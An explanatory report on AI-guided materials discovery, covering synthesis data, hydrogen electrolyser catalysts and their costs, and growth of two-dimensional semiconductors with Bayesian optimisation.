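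*Closed‐Loop Solid‐State Synthesis Planning for Materials Discovery With Large Language Models* describes making previously unreported materials that might serve as solid electrolytes for batteries. A language model proposed the recipes, drawing on recipes from 4,407 papers. This is a counterexample to the view that old recipes can't help with new materials. But experts gave feedback on the recipes along the way, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the data.

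Sun's best result came from reading the unusual recipes rather than training a model on all of them. One paper explained that the usual three ingredients for the oxide Sr₂FeMoO₆ form a very stable by-product, SrMoO₄, which uses up 93% of the energy available to drive the reaction. Its recipe avoided this by combining strontium and iron first, then adding molybdenum. Sun and colleagues found 20 similar cases in the dataset and worked out a general rule: solids react two at a time where their grains touch, so a chemist should choose ingredients that keep most of the energy for the last step. When a robotic laboratory tested the rule on 35 known oxides, the unusual ingredients often did better than the standard ones. The rule later became part of ARROWS³, the algorithm for choosing starting powders.

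### What a failed experiment is worth

A model trained only on successful experiments can't learn which conditions lead to failure. If every published sheet of a material grew between 700 and 800 °C, the model can't predict whether 850 °C would improve the sheet or destroy it. Data from a few failed attempts at 850 °C would answer the question, but chemists gain little by publishing them.

In the discussion, Sun argued for publishing serious failed attempts that tried a range of conditions, but not every failure, since much of the trial and error would be noise. One example was the failed attempts by Narayan and colleagues to make sulfides and selenides. The argument about noise is weaker for a robot, which can store a failure as easily as a success and in the same format.

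Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. Rob Evans asked at the same meeting whether it means the wrong product, no product or unexpected side products. The distinction matters for training a model, because a sample that contains unreacted ingredients may just need more time, while one that contains a stable by-product may need a different route. A yes-or-no label would lose this information, so the Foundry's schemas should record what the robots made even when it wasn't the target material.

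Sun and David expect that within a few years robots will produce more high-quality synthesis data from single sources than all the recipes published so far. But in the discussion Sun said that fundamental work on synthesis and algorithms should come before robotic laboratories. Sun was also sceptical about designing data standards in advance, because researchers find out what a standard needs while doing the science. The Foundry is attempting all of this at once, which could work if the team is willing to revise its schemas after the first few thousand samples.

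### Learning from a sparse sample

Even 50,000 experiments would cover only a small fraction of the possible recipes. If one compound made by one route has six process variables with ten settings each, there are a million combinations, and 50,000 experiments would cover 5% of them. Divided equally among 100 such compounds, they would allow 500 experiments for each, or 0.05% of its combinations.

A model doesn't need data on all million combinations, because their results are related. If quality rises and falls smoothly with each variable, a quadratic formula may describe it well. With six variables, the formula has one constant, six slopes, six curvatures and 15 terms for pairs of variables that influence each other, and 500 experiments are plenty to estimate these 28 numbers.

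Often only a few of the variables matter much. If quality depends on just two of the six, those two have only 100 combinations, and 500 randomly chosen experiments will test each one about five times. This works even if no one knows in advance which two matter. It is one reason to spread experiments out instead of changing one setting at a time.

Simulations can reduce the burden further. If a calculation gets the trend right but is off by an amount that varies slowly, the model only has to learn the correction:

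measured result = calculated result + correction

The university's plan to combine simulations with experiments of varying accuracy relies on this kind of saving. It works less well when the calculation leaves out something important, such as a by-product.

Abrupt changes are the main problem for all these shortcuts. A crystal may grow well up to 850 °C and decompose at 870 °C. A smooth curve through measurements at 800 and 900 °C would put the decline in the wrong place and make it too gentle. Active learning helps because the software can test more samples where the results change fastest.

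### Where the models will probably fail

A model's predictions are much more reliable between experiments than beyond them. In a Gaussian process with a length scale of 150 °C, the correlation between two results 450 °C apart is about 0.01, so a forecast that far from any data is close to the average of the training data. The Gaussian process at least reports a large uncertainty there, while many neural networks would give a precise number without any sign that it is unreliable.

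Chemistry has no such scale of distance. Sun said in the discussion that many of the principles that work for oxides do poorly for sulfides, though a model might treat sulfides as slightly altered oxides because sulphur sits just below oxygen in the periodic table. Sun guessed that this is because hot oxides usually release oxygen gas, while sulfides often produce liquid sulphur, which changes how the reaction proceeds. The rule about saving energy for the last step also fails in some sulfides and in compounds made only of metals.

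The Foundry's first three targets involve different types of material. The hydrogen catalysts are oxides, the coatings are alloys, and many two-dimensional semiconductors are sulfides or selenides. If the 50,000 experiments were divided equally, each area would have fewer than 17,000, and those on oxides might not help much with the other two. The university says the approach can be applied to alloys, oxides, organic molecules and porous crystals. That may well be true of the method, but a model trained on one of these groups can't be expected to produce recipes for another.

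How the team tests its models will strongly affect how good they look. If it sets aside a random tenth of the samples, most will have close neighbours in the training data, perhaps from the same plate, and the model will score well without having learned much chemistry. Withholding whole families of compounds would be a fairer test. The model's recipes should then beat a typical chemist's first attempt at an oxide of several metals, which Sun and David describe as grinding together the common oxides or carbonates and firing them between 700 and 1,100 °C.

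### What today's foundation models are trained on

*A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) lists planning how to make materials among six uses for foundation models, alongside predicting properties and designing structures. But most existing models are trained on one kind of data about materials.

A 2026 preprint, *Domain-Informed AI Multimodal Foundation Model for Materials Science*, counts 58 new foundation models in the field. Osama (2026) reports in *Materials AI Is Advancing Fast, but One Big Piece Is Still Missing* that 41 of them deal with inorganic crystals and other arrangements of atoms. Fifty-two use a single type of data, and only six combine several, such as crystal structures with microscope images or spectra. None of those six has physical laws explicitly built in. The preprint proposes a model that would combine several types of data and build in physical laws, but nobody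 has demonstrated it yet. The Foundry's plan to link recipes, spectra, images and simulations would put it among the few efforts that combine several types of data.

Some evidence suggests that new data would help more than a new model design. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares how different models represent the same materials internally. Models trained on the same dataset almost always learned the same information, while models trained on different datasets often learned information that didn't overlap. The paper concludes that materials models are "not yet foundational" and need much more diverse training data. It points to the data behind UMA, a Meta model trained on about half a billion atomic structures. The Foundry's 50,000 experiments would be one ten-thousandth as many, so the team will almost certainly have to adapt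 a model already trained on calculations or text.

Adapting a model this way can work well. *MatVerse* (2026), from November, describes a general model with 35 billion parameters that was trained further on materials science. The model then scored close to much larger commercial models on three sets of test questions, one of which has 1,153 questions that combine images and text. The questions test whether a model knows facts, can calculate and can read scientific figures, but not whether it can propose a recipe that works in a furnace.

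## What would a better catalyst have to do to make clean hydrogen cheaper?

Even a catalyst recipe that works in the furnace may not make clean hydrogen cheap enough to compete with hydrogen made from fossil fuels. The world uses more than 97 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, and about 99% of it comes from fossil fuels, according to Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Stable acidic oxygen-evolving catalyst discovery through mixed accelerations*.

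### Two half-reactions

In one compact type of electrolyser, the electrodes sit on either side of a proton-exchange membrane, a thin sheet of acidic plastic that lets protons (hydrogen nuclei) through. At one electrode, the anode, water breaks up into oxygen, protons and electrons:

2 H₂O → O₂ + 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻

The protons cross the membrane while the electrons travel round the outside circuit. They meet at the other electrode, the cathode, and form hydrogen:

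4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻ → 2 H₂

Splitting water at room temperature takes at least 1.23 V. A working cell needs more, partly because its membrane and metal parts resist the current and partly because each reaction needs some extra voltage (the overpotential). The overpotential is usually much larger on the oxygen side than on the hydrogen side. To form one oxygen molecule, the catalyst has to remove four electrons and four protons from two water molecules and join the oxygen atoms together. Forming a hydrogen molecule takes only two electrons, and platinum catalyzes that reaction with very little loss.

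The anode is also strongly acidic, and its voltage is high enough to oxidise almost anything, so most metals dissolve there. Iridium oxide is the main exception, but iridium is among the rarest metals in industrial use. Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*, point out that iridium is a by-product of mining for platinum and related metals, so supply barely responds to demand. The price has reached US$164 a gram, according to Qiu, Sellers and colleagues (2025), in *Low-iridium stabilized ruthenium oxide anode catalyst for durable proton-exchange membrane water electrolysis*.

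Commercial membrane cells commonly contain about 2 mg of iridium per square centimetre. At 2 amperes per square centimetre and 1.7 volts, each square centimetre draws 3.4 watts, so a gigawatt of electrolysers needs about 590 kg of iridium. Ten gigawatts would use most of the world's annual production of roughly 7 or 8 tonnes.

Alkaline electrolysers avoid the problem because their electrolyte is a solution such as potassium hydroxide, in which cheap oxides of nickel, iron and cobalt hold up much better. Alkaline electrolysers dominate the market today, but they have usually run at a lower current per unit of electrode area, so they need larger electrodes for the same output.

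### How the alternatives to iridium dissolve

The most promising substitute for iridium oxide in acid is ruthenium oxide, which is more active and costs about a tenth as much. But during the reaction, some of the ruthenium oxidises further and dissolves as RuO₄. Each lost atom leaves a gap in the crystal, and the structure eventually collapses. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, pure ruthenium oxide failed within tens of hours at 2 A/cm².

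Adding other metals can make ruthenium dissolve more slowly. The same team calculated that an iridium atom just below the surface can raise the energy needed to remove a neighbouring ruthenium atom by 0.20 eV. If the barrier to dissolving rises by the same amount, the formula for reaction rates implies that ruthenium would dissolve about a thousand times more slowly at 60 °C.

Experiments showed the same trend. When iridium made up 4% of the metal atoms, the catalyst held its voltage for just over 200 hours. At 8%, the voltage rose by between 32 and 126 mV over 1,000 hours, depending on the batch. At 14%, it rose by less than 3 millionths of a volt an hour in a 1,500-hour test.

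The way the catalyst was made mattered as much as its composition. To spread the iridium evenly, the team first formed tiny alloy particles on carbon at 800 °C, then heated them in air, which oxidised the metals and burned off the carbon. A catalyst made by mixing iridium oxide with ruthenium oxide, with the same amount of iridium, failed within 20 hours. This result supports the Materials Data Foundry's plan to record recipes together with results.

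Oxides without precious metals tend to dissolve faster. *Overcoming Hurdles in Oxygen Evolution Catalyst Discovery via Codesign* explains that the dissolved metal can pass through the membrane and settle on the other electrode, which lowers performance. Catalysts can also come off the membrane or pick up impurities. For these reasons, *Failure mechanisms in PEM water electrolyzers* (2025) concludes that better catalyst materials alone have only a limited effect on the whole system.

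### What the Foundry's target means

The National University of Singapore wants mixed-metal oxide catalysts that run for more than 10,000 hours at 2 A/cm², with a full-cell voltage of around 1.7 V. Its launch release describes this as "weeks of industrial operation without performance drop", but 10,000 hours is about 60 weeks, so the target is much harder to meet than that wording suggests.

The voltage determines how much electricity the cell uses. A kilogram of hydrogen contains 496 moles of H₂, each of which takes two moles of electrons, and a mole of electrons carries 96,485 coulombs of charge:

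496 × 2 × 96,485 = 95.7 million coulombs, or about 26,600 ampere-hours

At 1.7 V, making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 45 kWh of electricity, assuming that every electron ends up in hydrogen. Every extra 0.1 V adds 2.7 kWh.

The current and the running time determine how much hydrogen is made. At 2 A/cm², 10,000 hours gives 20,000 ampere-hours per square centimetre. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 26,600 ampere-hours, so each square centimetre, about the size of a fingernail, produces 0.75 kg.

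The university doesn't say which type of cell it means. This matters because a new catalyst would save electricity but no iridium in an alkaline cell, and might save both in an acidic one. The figures of 2 A/cm² and 1.7 V are identical to the ultimate target for alkaline cells in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Technical Targets for Liquid Alkaline Electrolyzer Stacks and Systems*, where the target for 2026 is 1 A/cm² at 1.8 V. The acidic type still seems more likely, since Jason Hattrick-Simpers and Brandon Sutherland both co-wrote the Toronto study that searched for acid-resistant catalysts.

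For acidic cells, the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) set a 2025 target of 3 A/cm² at 1.9 V and a lifetime of 80,000 hours, up from 60,000 at the time. The Foundry's 10,000 hours would be an impressive laboratory result, but only an eighth of the lifetime a commercial plant needs. The university states no limit on precious metal, which makes its target much easier to meet.

### How close are existing cells?

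The ruthenium catalyst with 14% iridium has also passed an industrial test. De Nora Tech, an electrode manufacturer, ran it in a 25 cm² membrane cell with 0.43 mg of iridium per square centimetre, raising the current in steps to 2 A/cm². The voltage rose from 1.94 to 2.00 V in the first 500 hours, then drifted down to 1.99 V. The test ended after 1,600 hours only because the company needed the equipment.

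That is about 0.3 V above the Foundry's target, so each kilogram of hydrogen takes about 8 kWh more electricity to make. The anode catalyst probably accounts for only part of the gap, because a comparison cell with almost three times as much iridium needed only slightly less voltage. Much of the rest must come from the membrane, the contacts between layers or the operating conditions.

Cells that use iridium have come close to each half of the target separately. A company notice, *The eHy-1002 Iridium Catalyst Has Operated Stably for Over 15,000 Hours* (2025), reports a run well beyond 10,000 hours, and some laboratory cells have reached 2 A/cm² at about 1.7 V. To be a real advance, the Foundry's catalyst would have to do both at once with little or no iridium.

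Other researchers are reducing the amount of iridium that electrolysers need. Hydrogen Newsletter's *Powering the Future* lists American targets for the total precious metal on both electrodes: 0.5 mg/cm² in 2026, down from 3.0 in 2022, and eventually 0.125. The Max Planck Institute for Chemical Energy Conversion's *New strategy for stable hydrogen production with minimal use of iridium* describes an iridium layer a few nanometres thick, with a loading of 0.2 mg/cm², that ran for more than 1,000 hours. At that loading, ten gigawatts of electrolysers would need about 0.6 tonnes of iridium instead of 5.9. If such thin layers last long enough, there will be much less need to replace iridium altogether.

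It is still an open question how long thin layers will last. In *Durable Thin-Film Porous Transport Electrodes for High Current Density PEM Water Electrolysis* (2026), a cell with 0.4 mg/cm² of iridium lost 6 millionths of a volt an hour. At that rate, it would lose 0.06 V over 10,000 hours and almost 0.5 V over 80,000.

The arrangement of a catalyst's atoms can also greatly affect its durability. AlphaGalileo reports on a nickel catalyst that researchers made in an ordered and a disordered form. In a durability test, the disordered form lost about 54% of its nickel and the ordered form lost 9%. A three-cell stack with the ordered catalyst ran for 3,000 hours and lost less than 2% of its performance. Ordering depends heavily on how a sample was heated and cooled, so the Foundry's records could help.

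### What AI-guided searches have found

Bai's team in Toronto looked for oxides that combine ruthenium with one or two of 42 other elements. In each of 379 experiments, they dissolved metal salts, tried to turn the solution into a gel, and dried and heated any gel that formed. One model predicted whether a mixture would gel, and another predicted whether the product would be an active catalyst.

The most original part of the design was a third model, which predicted how much ruthenium would dissolve. It used the recipe and measurements of the finished sample's structure, composition and activity, which took about ten minutes per sample. A model without these measurements was sometimes wrong by more than a factor of ten. Adding them eliminated all of those errors, but the predictions were still off by 65% on average.

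The team started with 100 simple oxides and 50 random combinations. Experts then picked 50 samples, the first two models picked the next 50, and all three models guided the choice of the last 100. The other 29 experiments checked reproducibility. Only about 60% of the experts' mixtures formed a gel, compared with all 50 that the two models chose. In a two-hour test, the median loss of ruthenium was 1.74% in the experts' round, 0.79% in the next and 0.34% in the last. The rounds that used models did better, but they also had more data to build on, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the models.

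The catalyst that best balanced efficiency and durability contains five parts ruthenium, four parts zinc and one part zirconium. Its overpotential was 0.194 V at a current density of 0.01 A/cm². In two hours it lost 0.046% of its ruthenium, a twelfth as much as plain ruthenium oxide and almost as little as an oxide that was half iridium. About a fifth of the zinc dissolved, but the team suspects that zinc helps mainly early on, by keeping the ruthenium from oxidising too far.

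Jenewein and colleagues describe a larger search, run by the American company Lila Sciences, that left out iridium and ruthenium. The company's robots tested 2,942 oxides made from 26 elements, about 240 a week, with people moving samples between stations. Each sample ran for ten minutes at 0.01 A/cm² and then went through a short stress test. X-ray measurements before and after showed how much metal the sample had lost.

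The search led to palladium oxides, which chemists had considered rather inactive. In the best one, about 99.9% of the metal atoms are palladium and the rest are indium and manganese. It ran in sulphuric acid for 1,000 hours with an overpotential below 0.5 V and kept 96% of its palladium, while plain palladium oxide exceeded 0.5 V after about 200 hours. Its initial overpotential was 0.45 V, compared with 0.41 V for a ruthenium oxide film on the same equipment. That difference would add about 1 kWh to the electricity needed per kilogram of hydrogen. Palladium is a precious metal too, but the world produces more than ten times as much palladium as iridium.

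The company's comparison of search methods is relevant to the Foundry. The researchers replayed the finished experiments with different rules for choosing the next sample. Expected improvement, the standard rule, was adapted to two goals and did about as well as random choice. A large language model choosing by itself did worse, and the company's system, which switched between strategies, did best. This is one company's test on its own data, but it suggests that expected improvement may work poorly when the choices include many different elements.

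In *Leveraging data mining, active learning, and domain adaptation for efficient discovery*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) used published data, new experiments and active learning to find an oxide of ruthenium, manganese, calcium and praseodymium.

Both the Toronto and the Lila searches tested catalysts in liquid acid, without a complete membrane cell. A full test requires a membrane electrode assembly, which is the membrane with a catalyst layer on each side. According to *High-throughput parallelized testing of membrane electrode assemblies for CO2 reduction*, researchers have to assemble and test a related type of cell one at a time, which takes a lot of time and labour. At the June conference, Calvin Phan presented AutoMEA, an automated electrolyser for self-driving laboratories, which could help remove this bottleneck. AI4X lists the talk without any results, so it isn't clear how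 many cells the device can test or for how long.

The next day, Paolo Vincenzo Freiesleben de Blasio spoke on the autonomous discovery of nickel–molybdenum catalysts for green hydrogen, but the programme gave no figures for this talk either. Nickel–molybdenum usually works on the hydrogen side of alkaline cells, so it could replace platinum but not iridium. *Multiphase NiMo with spatially separated active sites enabled by data-assisted synthesis* (2026) reports a catalyst of this kind that ran for 100 hours at 0.4 A/cm² and about 2.0 V in an anion-exchange-membrane cell, which has a membrane but runs under alkaline conditions.

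### A test that takes 14 months

A 10,000-hour test takes almost 14 months, which is far too slow for a self-driving laboratory. If the Foundry spends two years of a five-year grant on building, it has time for only two such tests in a row. It could run many cells side by side, but the software would get to learn from a full set of results only once before the final round. The team will therefore need shorter tests, and current ones are very far from the target:

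| Test | Cell | Current (A/cm²) | Hours | Hydrogen per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry target | Not stated | 2 | 10,000 | 750 g |
| Qiu and colleagues | Membrane cell, 25 cm² | Up to 2 | 1,600 | Up to 120 g |
| Nickel–molybdenum cathode | Anion-exchange-membrane cell | 0.4 | 100 | 1.5 g |
| Jenewein and colleagues, long test | Sulphuric acid | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.38 g |
| Bai and colleagues, long test | Sulphuric acid | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0075 g |
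| Bai and colleagues, screening | Sulphuric acid | 0.01 | 2 | 0.00075 g |

(The hydrogen figures follow from the current and the time, again assuming no losses.)

The Toronto screening test involves a millionth of the charge in the Foundry's target, and its results can't be reliably extrapolated that far. If the best catalyst lost ruthenium at a constant 0.046% every two hours, it would have none left after about 4,300 hours. If the loss depends on the total charge instead, the ruthenium would be gone after 22 hours at 2 A/cm². But in the 20-hour tests, most of the dissolving happened in the first two hours. If the loss keeps slowing, the catalyst could last for years.

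Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, higher currents or rapid changes in voltage. Suppose a catalyst fails through one process with an energy barrier of 0.5 eV. Raising the temperature from 60 to 90 °C makes that process about four times as fast, so a 2,400-hour test would replace one of 10,000 hours. With a barrier of 1 eV, the process becomes about 18 times as fast and the test takes 560 hours. The team would have to measure the barrier for each type of catalyst and check that the extra heat doesn't cause a new kind of damage, for example to the membrane.

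The Lila experiments suggest that short stress tests are useful for rejecting bad catalysts but poor at predicting how long a good one will last. A cobalt oxide got worse during the stress test and failed within four hours in the next stage. Plain palladium oxide and the two improved versions all got better during the stress test, but the plain oxide's overpotential later crossed 0.5 V at about 200 hours, one improved version's crossed it at about 470 hours, and the other's did not cross it within 1,000 hours. Metal loss during screening was also misleading. Leading samples lost 25 to 40% of their metal during screening, while a thicker film of the best one lost only 4% of its palladium in 1,000 hours.

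Voltage is an unreliable sign of damage in a short test. Bai and colleagues found no correlation between changes in voltage and the amount of ruthenium that dissolved. A short test would also have to detect very small changes. The American target for 2025 allows voltage to rise by 2.25 mV per 1,000 hours, or about 0.2 mV in a 100-hour test. A small change in temperature can affect voltage more than that.

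Measuring the dissolved metal is more sensitive. Geiger and colleagues proposed the stability number, which is the number of oxygen molecules produced for every metal atom that dissolves. To meet the Foundry's target, each square centimetre has to produce about 187 moles of oxygen. If it carries 2 mg of ruthenium and can lose no more than a tenth of it, the stability number must be about 94 million. A laboratory can estimate this number within days. But it does not account for catalyst that flakes off, as the ruthenium oxide film in the Lila test did after 615 hours.

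Time-series forecasting may also speed up stability tests, by fitting a model to the early data and predicting the rest. Manuel Kober-Czerny spoke about this at the conference. To check such forecasts, the Foundry needs to run some catalysts until they fail, including ones that looked mediocre at first. Twenty test cells could test about 170 samples a year for 1,000 hours each, and a few more cells could run for the full 10,000 hours from the start. Many of those tests would have to be repeats, because batches of the same ruthenium catalyst with 8% iridium differed fourfold in how fast they aged.

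### How much cheaper would the hydrogen be?

A rough calculation shows how much a catalyst can change the price of hydrogen. Suppose a membrane cell runs at 1.9 V, and the pumps and other equipment use another 4 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. Electricity costs 6 US cents per kWh. The stack (the cells themselves) costs US$350 per kilowatt, the U.S. Department of Energy's 2022 figure, and lasts 60,000 hours. The rest of the plant costs US$1,150 per kilowatt, with yearly payments of a tenth of that. The plant runs for 6,000 hours a year. Apart from the stack figures, these are illustrative round numbers.

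| Cost | US$ per kg of hydrogen |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 3.27 |
| Stack | 0.29 |
| Rest of the plant | 0.97 |
| Maintenance | 0.30 |
| Total | 4.83 |

Electricity makes up about two-thirds of the total. The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the equipment the same size:

| Change | New total (US$ per kg) |
|---|---|
| Stack costs US$82 less per kilowatt because it uses less iridium | 4.76 |
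| Voltage falls from 1.9 to 1.8 V | 4.67 |
| Voltage falls from 1.9 to 1.7 V | 4.51 |
| Electricity costs 4 cents instead of 6 | 3.74 |
| Stack lasts 10,000 hours instead of 60,000 | 6.31 |

Qiu and colleagues estimate that replacing iridium oxide with their catalyst would save US$82 per kilowatt. That takes only 7 cents off a kilogram of hydrogen. Iridium is expensive, but each square centimetre of anode needs very little of it and makes a lot of hydrogen over its life, so the metal adds little to the cost per kilogram. The main reason to replace iridium is therefore supply, because manufacturers couldn't build the electrolysers without enough of it.

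Lowering the voltage would save more money. A cell that met the Foundry's target of 1.7 V and also used much less iridium would cut the price of hydrogen by about 8%, to US$4.45. The catalyst would account for only some of that saving, since part of the drop in voltage would have to come from better membranes and contacts. Manufacturers could also use a more active catalyst to run a higher current at the same voltage, which would reduce the number of cells they need.

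Durability matters most, mainly because a catalyst that wears out early can add more to the cost of hydrogen than a better one can save. If the catalyst wore out after 10,000 hours and the operator had to replace the whole stack, hydrogen would cost about US$1.50 more per kilogram, several times the savings from lower voltage and less iridium. The increase would be smaller if the operator could replace only the catalyst-coated membranes.

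The cost of clean hydrogen depends heavily on the price of electricity. The U.S. Department of Energy aimed for hydrogen at US$2 per kilogram by 2026 and US$1 by 2031. At 1.7 V, the cells alone use 45 kWh per kilogram, so even if the plant and its catalyst were free, electricity would have to cost 2.2 cents per kWh or less to meet the US$1 target.

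## What would it take to make the next generation of semiconductors?

The Materials Data Foundry has a target voltage, current and lifetime for its hydrogen materials, but no target figures for electronics. The National University of Singapore says only that the project will look for recipes for topological and "beyond-silicon" materials, which could lead to spintronic devices and to chips that waste less energy as heat. How hard that is depends on what goes wrong with silicon and what a factory would need from its replacement.

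### Why thin silicon leaks

In a transistor, current flows from a source to a drain through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. The gate, an electrode behind a thin insulator, switches the current off by raising an energy barrier in the channel. A few electrons always have enough heat energy to cross the barrier, so the current fades gradually as the gate voltage drops. The subthreshold swing is the change in gate voltage needed to reduce the current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, it is at least (*kT*/*e*) ln 10, or about 60 mV, where *e* is the charge of an electron.

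When the channel is very short, the drain also lowers the barrier, and the gate loses some of its control. If a chip allows 0.3 V for switching a transistor off, the current falls by a factor of 100,000 with a swing of 60 mV but only about 2,150 with a swing of 90 mV, so the transistor leaks 46 times as much. Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier that is only a few nanometres long.

Making the channel thinner helps because all of it is then close to the gate. But silicon bonds in three dimensions, so cutting it leaves surface atoms with unused ("dangling") bonds, which trap charge. As the layer gets thinner, electrons scatter more off these surfaces, which lowers their mobility. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Singapore, puts silicon's limit at gate lengths near 10 nm.

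Molybdenum disulfide comes in layers three atoms thick, with no dangling bonds on their faces. A single layer is less than a nanometre thick, so the gate controls all of it, yet electrons can still move through it fairly easily. Its band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to conduct, is about 1.8 eV compared with silicon's 1.1 eV, which makes tunnelling less likely. *Photonics in Flatland* (2025) cites a prediction that very small molybdenum disulfide transistors would leak over 100 times less than silicon ones. Processors also need a second type of transistor, which carries positive charges, and the leading candidate material for it is tungsten diselenide.

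*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) argues for a competing material, carbon nanotubes, and lists three requirements from an industry roadmap for silicon's successor: a body under 1 nm thick, fast charge carriers, and deposition below 400 °C. Two-dimensional semiconductors are naturally thin enough, but the temperature limit is much harder for them to meet.

The project's other two terms, "topological" and "spintronic", cover a wider range of materials. A topological material has an electronic structure that guarantees certain unusual conducting states, often at its surface, which ordinary imperfections can't easily destroy. Spintronic devices use an electron's charge and also its spin, which makes the electron a tiny magnet. One example is a magnetic memory cell, which keeps its data when the power is off. The iron–tin compound Fe₃Sn is both topological and magnetic, and might be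 useful in magnetic sensors.

### Growing a sheet three atoms thick

*Cross-Modal Characterization of Thin Film MoS2 Using Generative Models* (2025) gives a typical recipe for growing molybdenum disulfide from gases. The growers heat a two-inch sapphire wafer in hydrogen and hold it at the growth temperature for ten minutes. Then they let in hydrogen sulphide and molybdenum hexacarbonyl, a compound that evaporates easily, at about a fifteenth of atmospheric pressure. The wafer rotates during growth. The growers adjust the temperature, the flow of the molybdenum compound and the growth time to cover the wafer with a single layer and as few patches of a second layer as possible.

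The gases break up on the hot surface, and their atoms move around until they meet. According to Nanowerk's *Atomic imaging makes mechanism-driven growth of 2D materials possible* (2026), they first form disordered clusters, then partly ordered flat "embryos", and finally stable nuclei. Each nucleus grows into a crystal grain, often triangular, which spreads until it touches its neighbours.

The spacing of the nuclei therefore sets the size of the grains. One nucleus per square micrometre gives grains about 1 micrometre across, and 100 give grains of about 0.1 micrometres. Electrons scatter at the boundaries between grains, so small grains lower mobility and also make transistors differ from one another. If the grains were squares 300 nanometres across, about a third of all channels measuring 28 by 75 nanometres would cross a boundary. If they were 300 micrometres across, only about one in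 3,000 would.

One weakness of the gas method is that it produces small grains. *Recent advances in CMOS-compatible synthesis and integration of 2D materials* reports grains of a few hundred nanometres, compared with a few hundred micrometres for growth from powders. One remedy is to align the grains so that they merge without defects. *Kinetic acceleration of MoS2 growth by oxy metal organic chemical vapor deposition* (2026) reports well-aligned grains on 15 cm sapphire wafers cut at a slight angle, with an average mobility above 100 cm²/V·s. An earlier film by Kang and colleagues, grown on a 10 cm silicon wafer, reached a mobility of 30 cm²/V·s.

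Most settings affect the finished transistor in more than one way:

| Setting | Effect on the sheet | Effect on the transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Too much molybdenum | More nuclei, smaller grains, patches of a second layer | Lower mobility, more variation |
| Too little sulphur | Missing sulphur atoms | Trapped charge, shifted switching voltage |
| Lower temperature | Atoms travel less far, so grains are smaller | Lower mobility |
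| Too short a growth time | Gaps between grains | Some transistors don't conduct |
| Uneven gas flow | Coverage varies across the wafer | Transistors in different places behave differently |
| A surface that aligns the grains | Fewer faulty boundaries | Higher mobility, less variation |

The sheet then has to be moved from the sapphire to a silicon chip. The supplement to *Data-knowledge dual-driven intelligent framework* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common laboratory method for transferring a related material, rhenium diselenide. The researchers coat the sheet with a polymer, bake it, and float it on potassium hydroxide solution until the sheet comes loose. They rinse it three times, lay it on its new surface, dry and bake it again, and soak it in acetone for eight hours to remove the polymer. This works for a microscope sample. In a chip factory, the eight-hour soak would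 be a problem and the potassium a worse one, because potassium ions drift through a transistor's insulator and change its switching voltage.

Few published recipes contain enough detail for another laboratory to follow. Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, examined the methods in 475 papers on growing molybdenum disulfide from vapour, and only 115 of them (24%) met their standard. Four-fifths gave the growth temperature, but only about half gave the amounts of the starting materials, and 16% gave the distance from those materials to the wafer. (The review also gives a figure of 7%, but that is a share of all 1,573 papers at the start, most of which dropped out at an earlier check of their abstracts.)

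A robot could log all of these details, but a recipe that works in Singapore could still fail in a furnace of a different shape, because the distance's effect on gas flow depends on the tube. The team could test this by repeating some of its recipes in Toronto.

### Letting software choose the settings

Several groups have already used Bayesian optimisation, the Foundry's likely method, to grow such materials. An early example, *Bayesian Optimization for Controlled Chemical Vapor Deposition Growth of WS2* (Zhang, Tamura and colleagues, 2024), reports an 86.6% increase in the light emitted by single layers of tungsten disulfide within 13 rounds of optimisation.

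Three experiments from 2026 are closer to the Foundry's plans. Huang's group tried to make sheets of rhenium diselenide with as many branches as possible. Trice, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make indium selenide in only one of its several crystal forms (*Machine-Learning-Guided Polymorph Selection in Molecular Beam Epitaxy of In2Se3*). In Hong Kong, Bollampally, Sankar and colleagues (2026) grew the magnet Fe₃Sn (*Active learning molecular beam epitaxy of complex quantum materials*). The last two groups used molecular beam epitaxy, in which beams of atoms settle on a heated crystal in a vacuum.

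| Experiment | Runs | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 20 initial, 40 guided | Median branching score rose from 1.36 to 1.61 | The 20 initial runs |
| Trice and colleagues | 12 exploratory, 10 guided | Best share of the wanted form rose from 51% to 84% | The 12 exploratory runs |
| Bollampally and colleagues | 17 by people, 4 guided | Error of the model's forecasts halved to about 10% | The model's earlier forecasts |

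These are promising results from very few runs, but the baselines are weak. No group tested the software against an experienced grower, with both starting from the same point. Huang and colleagues stress that they needed under 1.3% of all possible combinations of settings, but that implies a grid of more than 4,600 experiments, which nobody would run. Trice and colleagues report a film that was 91% pure by X-ray measurement (84% by Raman) after "fewer than ten trials". That count leaves out the 12 exploratory runs, six comparison samples and an archive of older films that the model also learned from.

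The biggest gain in the indium selenide experiment came when the researchers dropped an assumption. They had required more selenium than indium in the beams, to avoid forming a different compound. Once they lifted this rule, the software chose conditions in the previously excluded region because its forecasts were most uncertain there. The first film contained 55% of the wanted form and the fifth contained 80%.

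The same team failed to make another form of indium selenide, a layered one with an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. This form seemed to need low temperatures, but the films grown at those temperatures had no crystal order. The team concluded that growing the film in a single step on sapphire was unsuitable, so better settings would not have helped. A laboratory that could switch to a different route, as the Foundry is meant to, might have succeeded.

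Fe₃Sn forms only in a narrow range of settings, with other iron–tin compounds forming on either side. Bollampally and colleagues argue that a Gaussian process is too smooth to describe such abrupt changes. They used a random forest instead, which averages many decision trees, each of which divides the settings at sharp thresholds. This choice makes physical sense, but the data do not yet show an advantage. On the first 17 films, the average error was 9.92 points out of 100 for the Gaussian process and 10.16 for the random forest. The headline result, the halved error, also concerns predicting a film's quality rather than making a better film.

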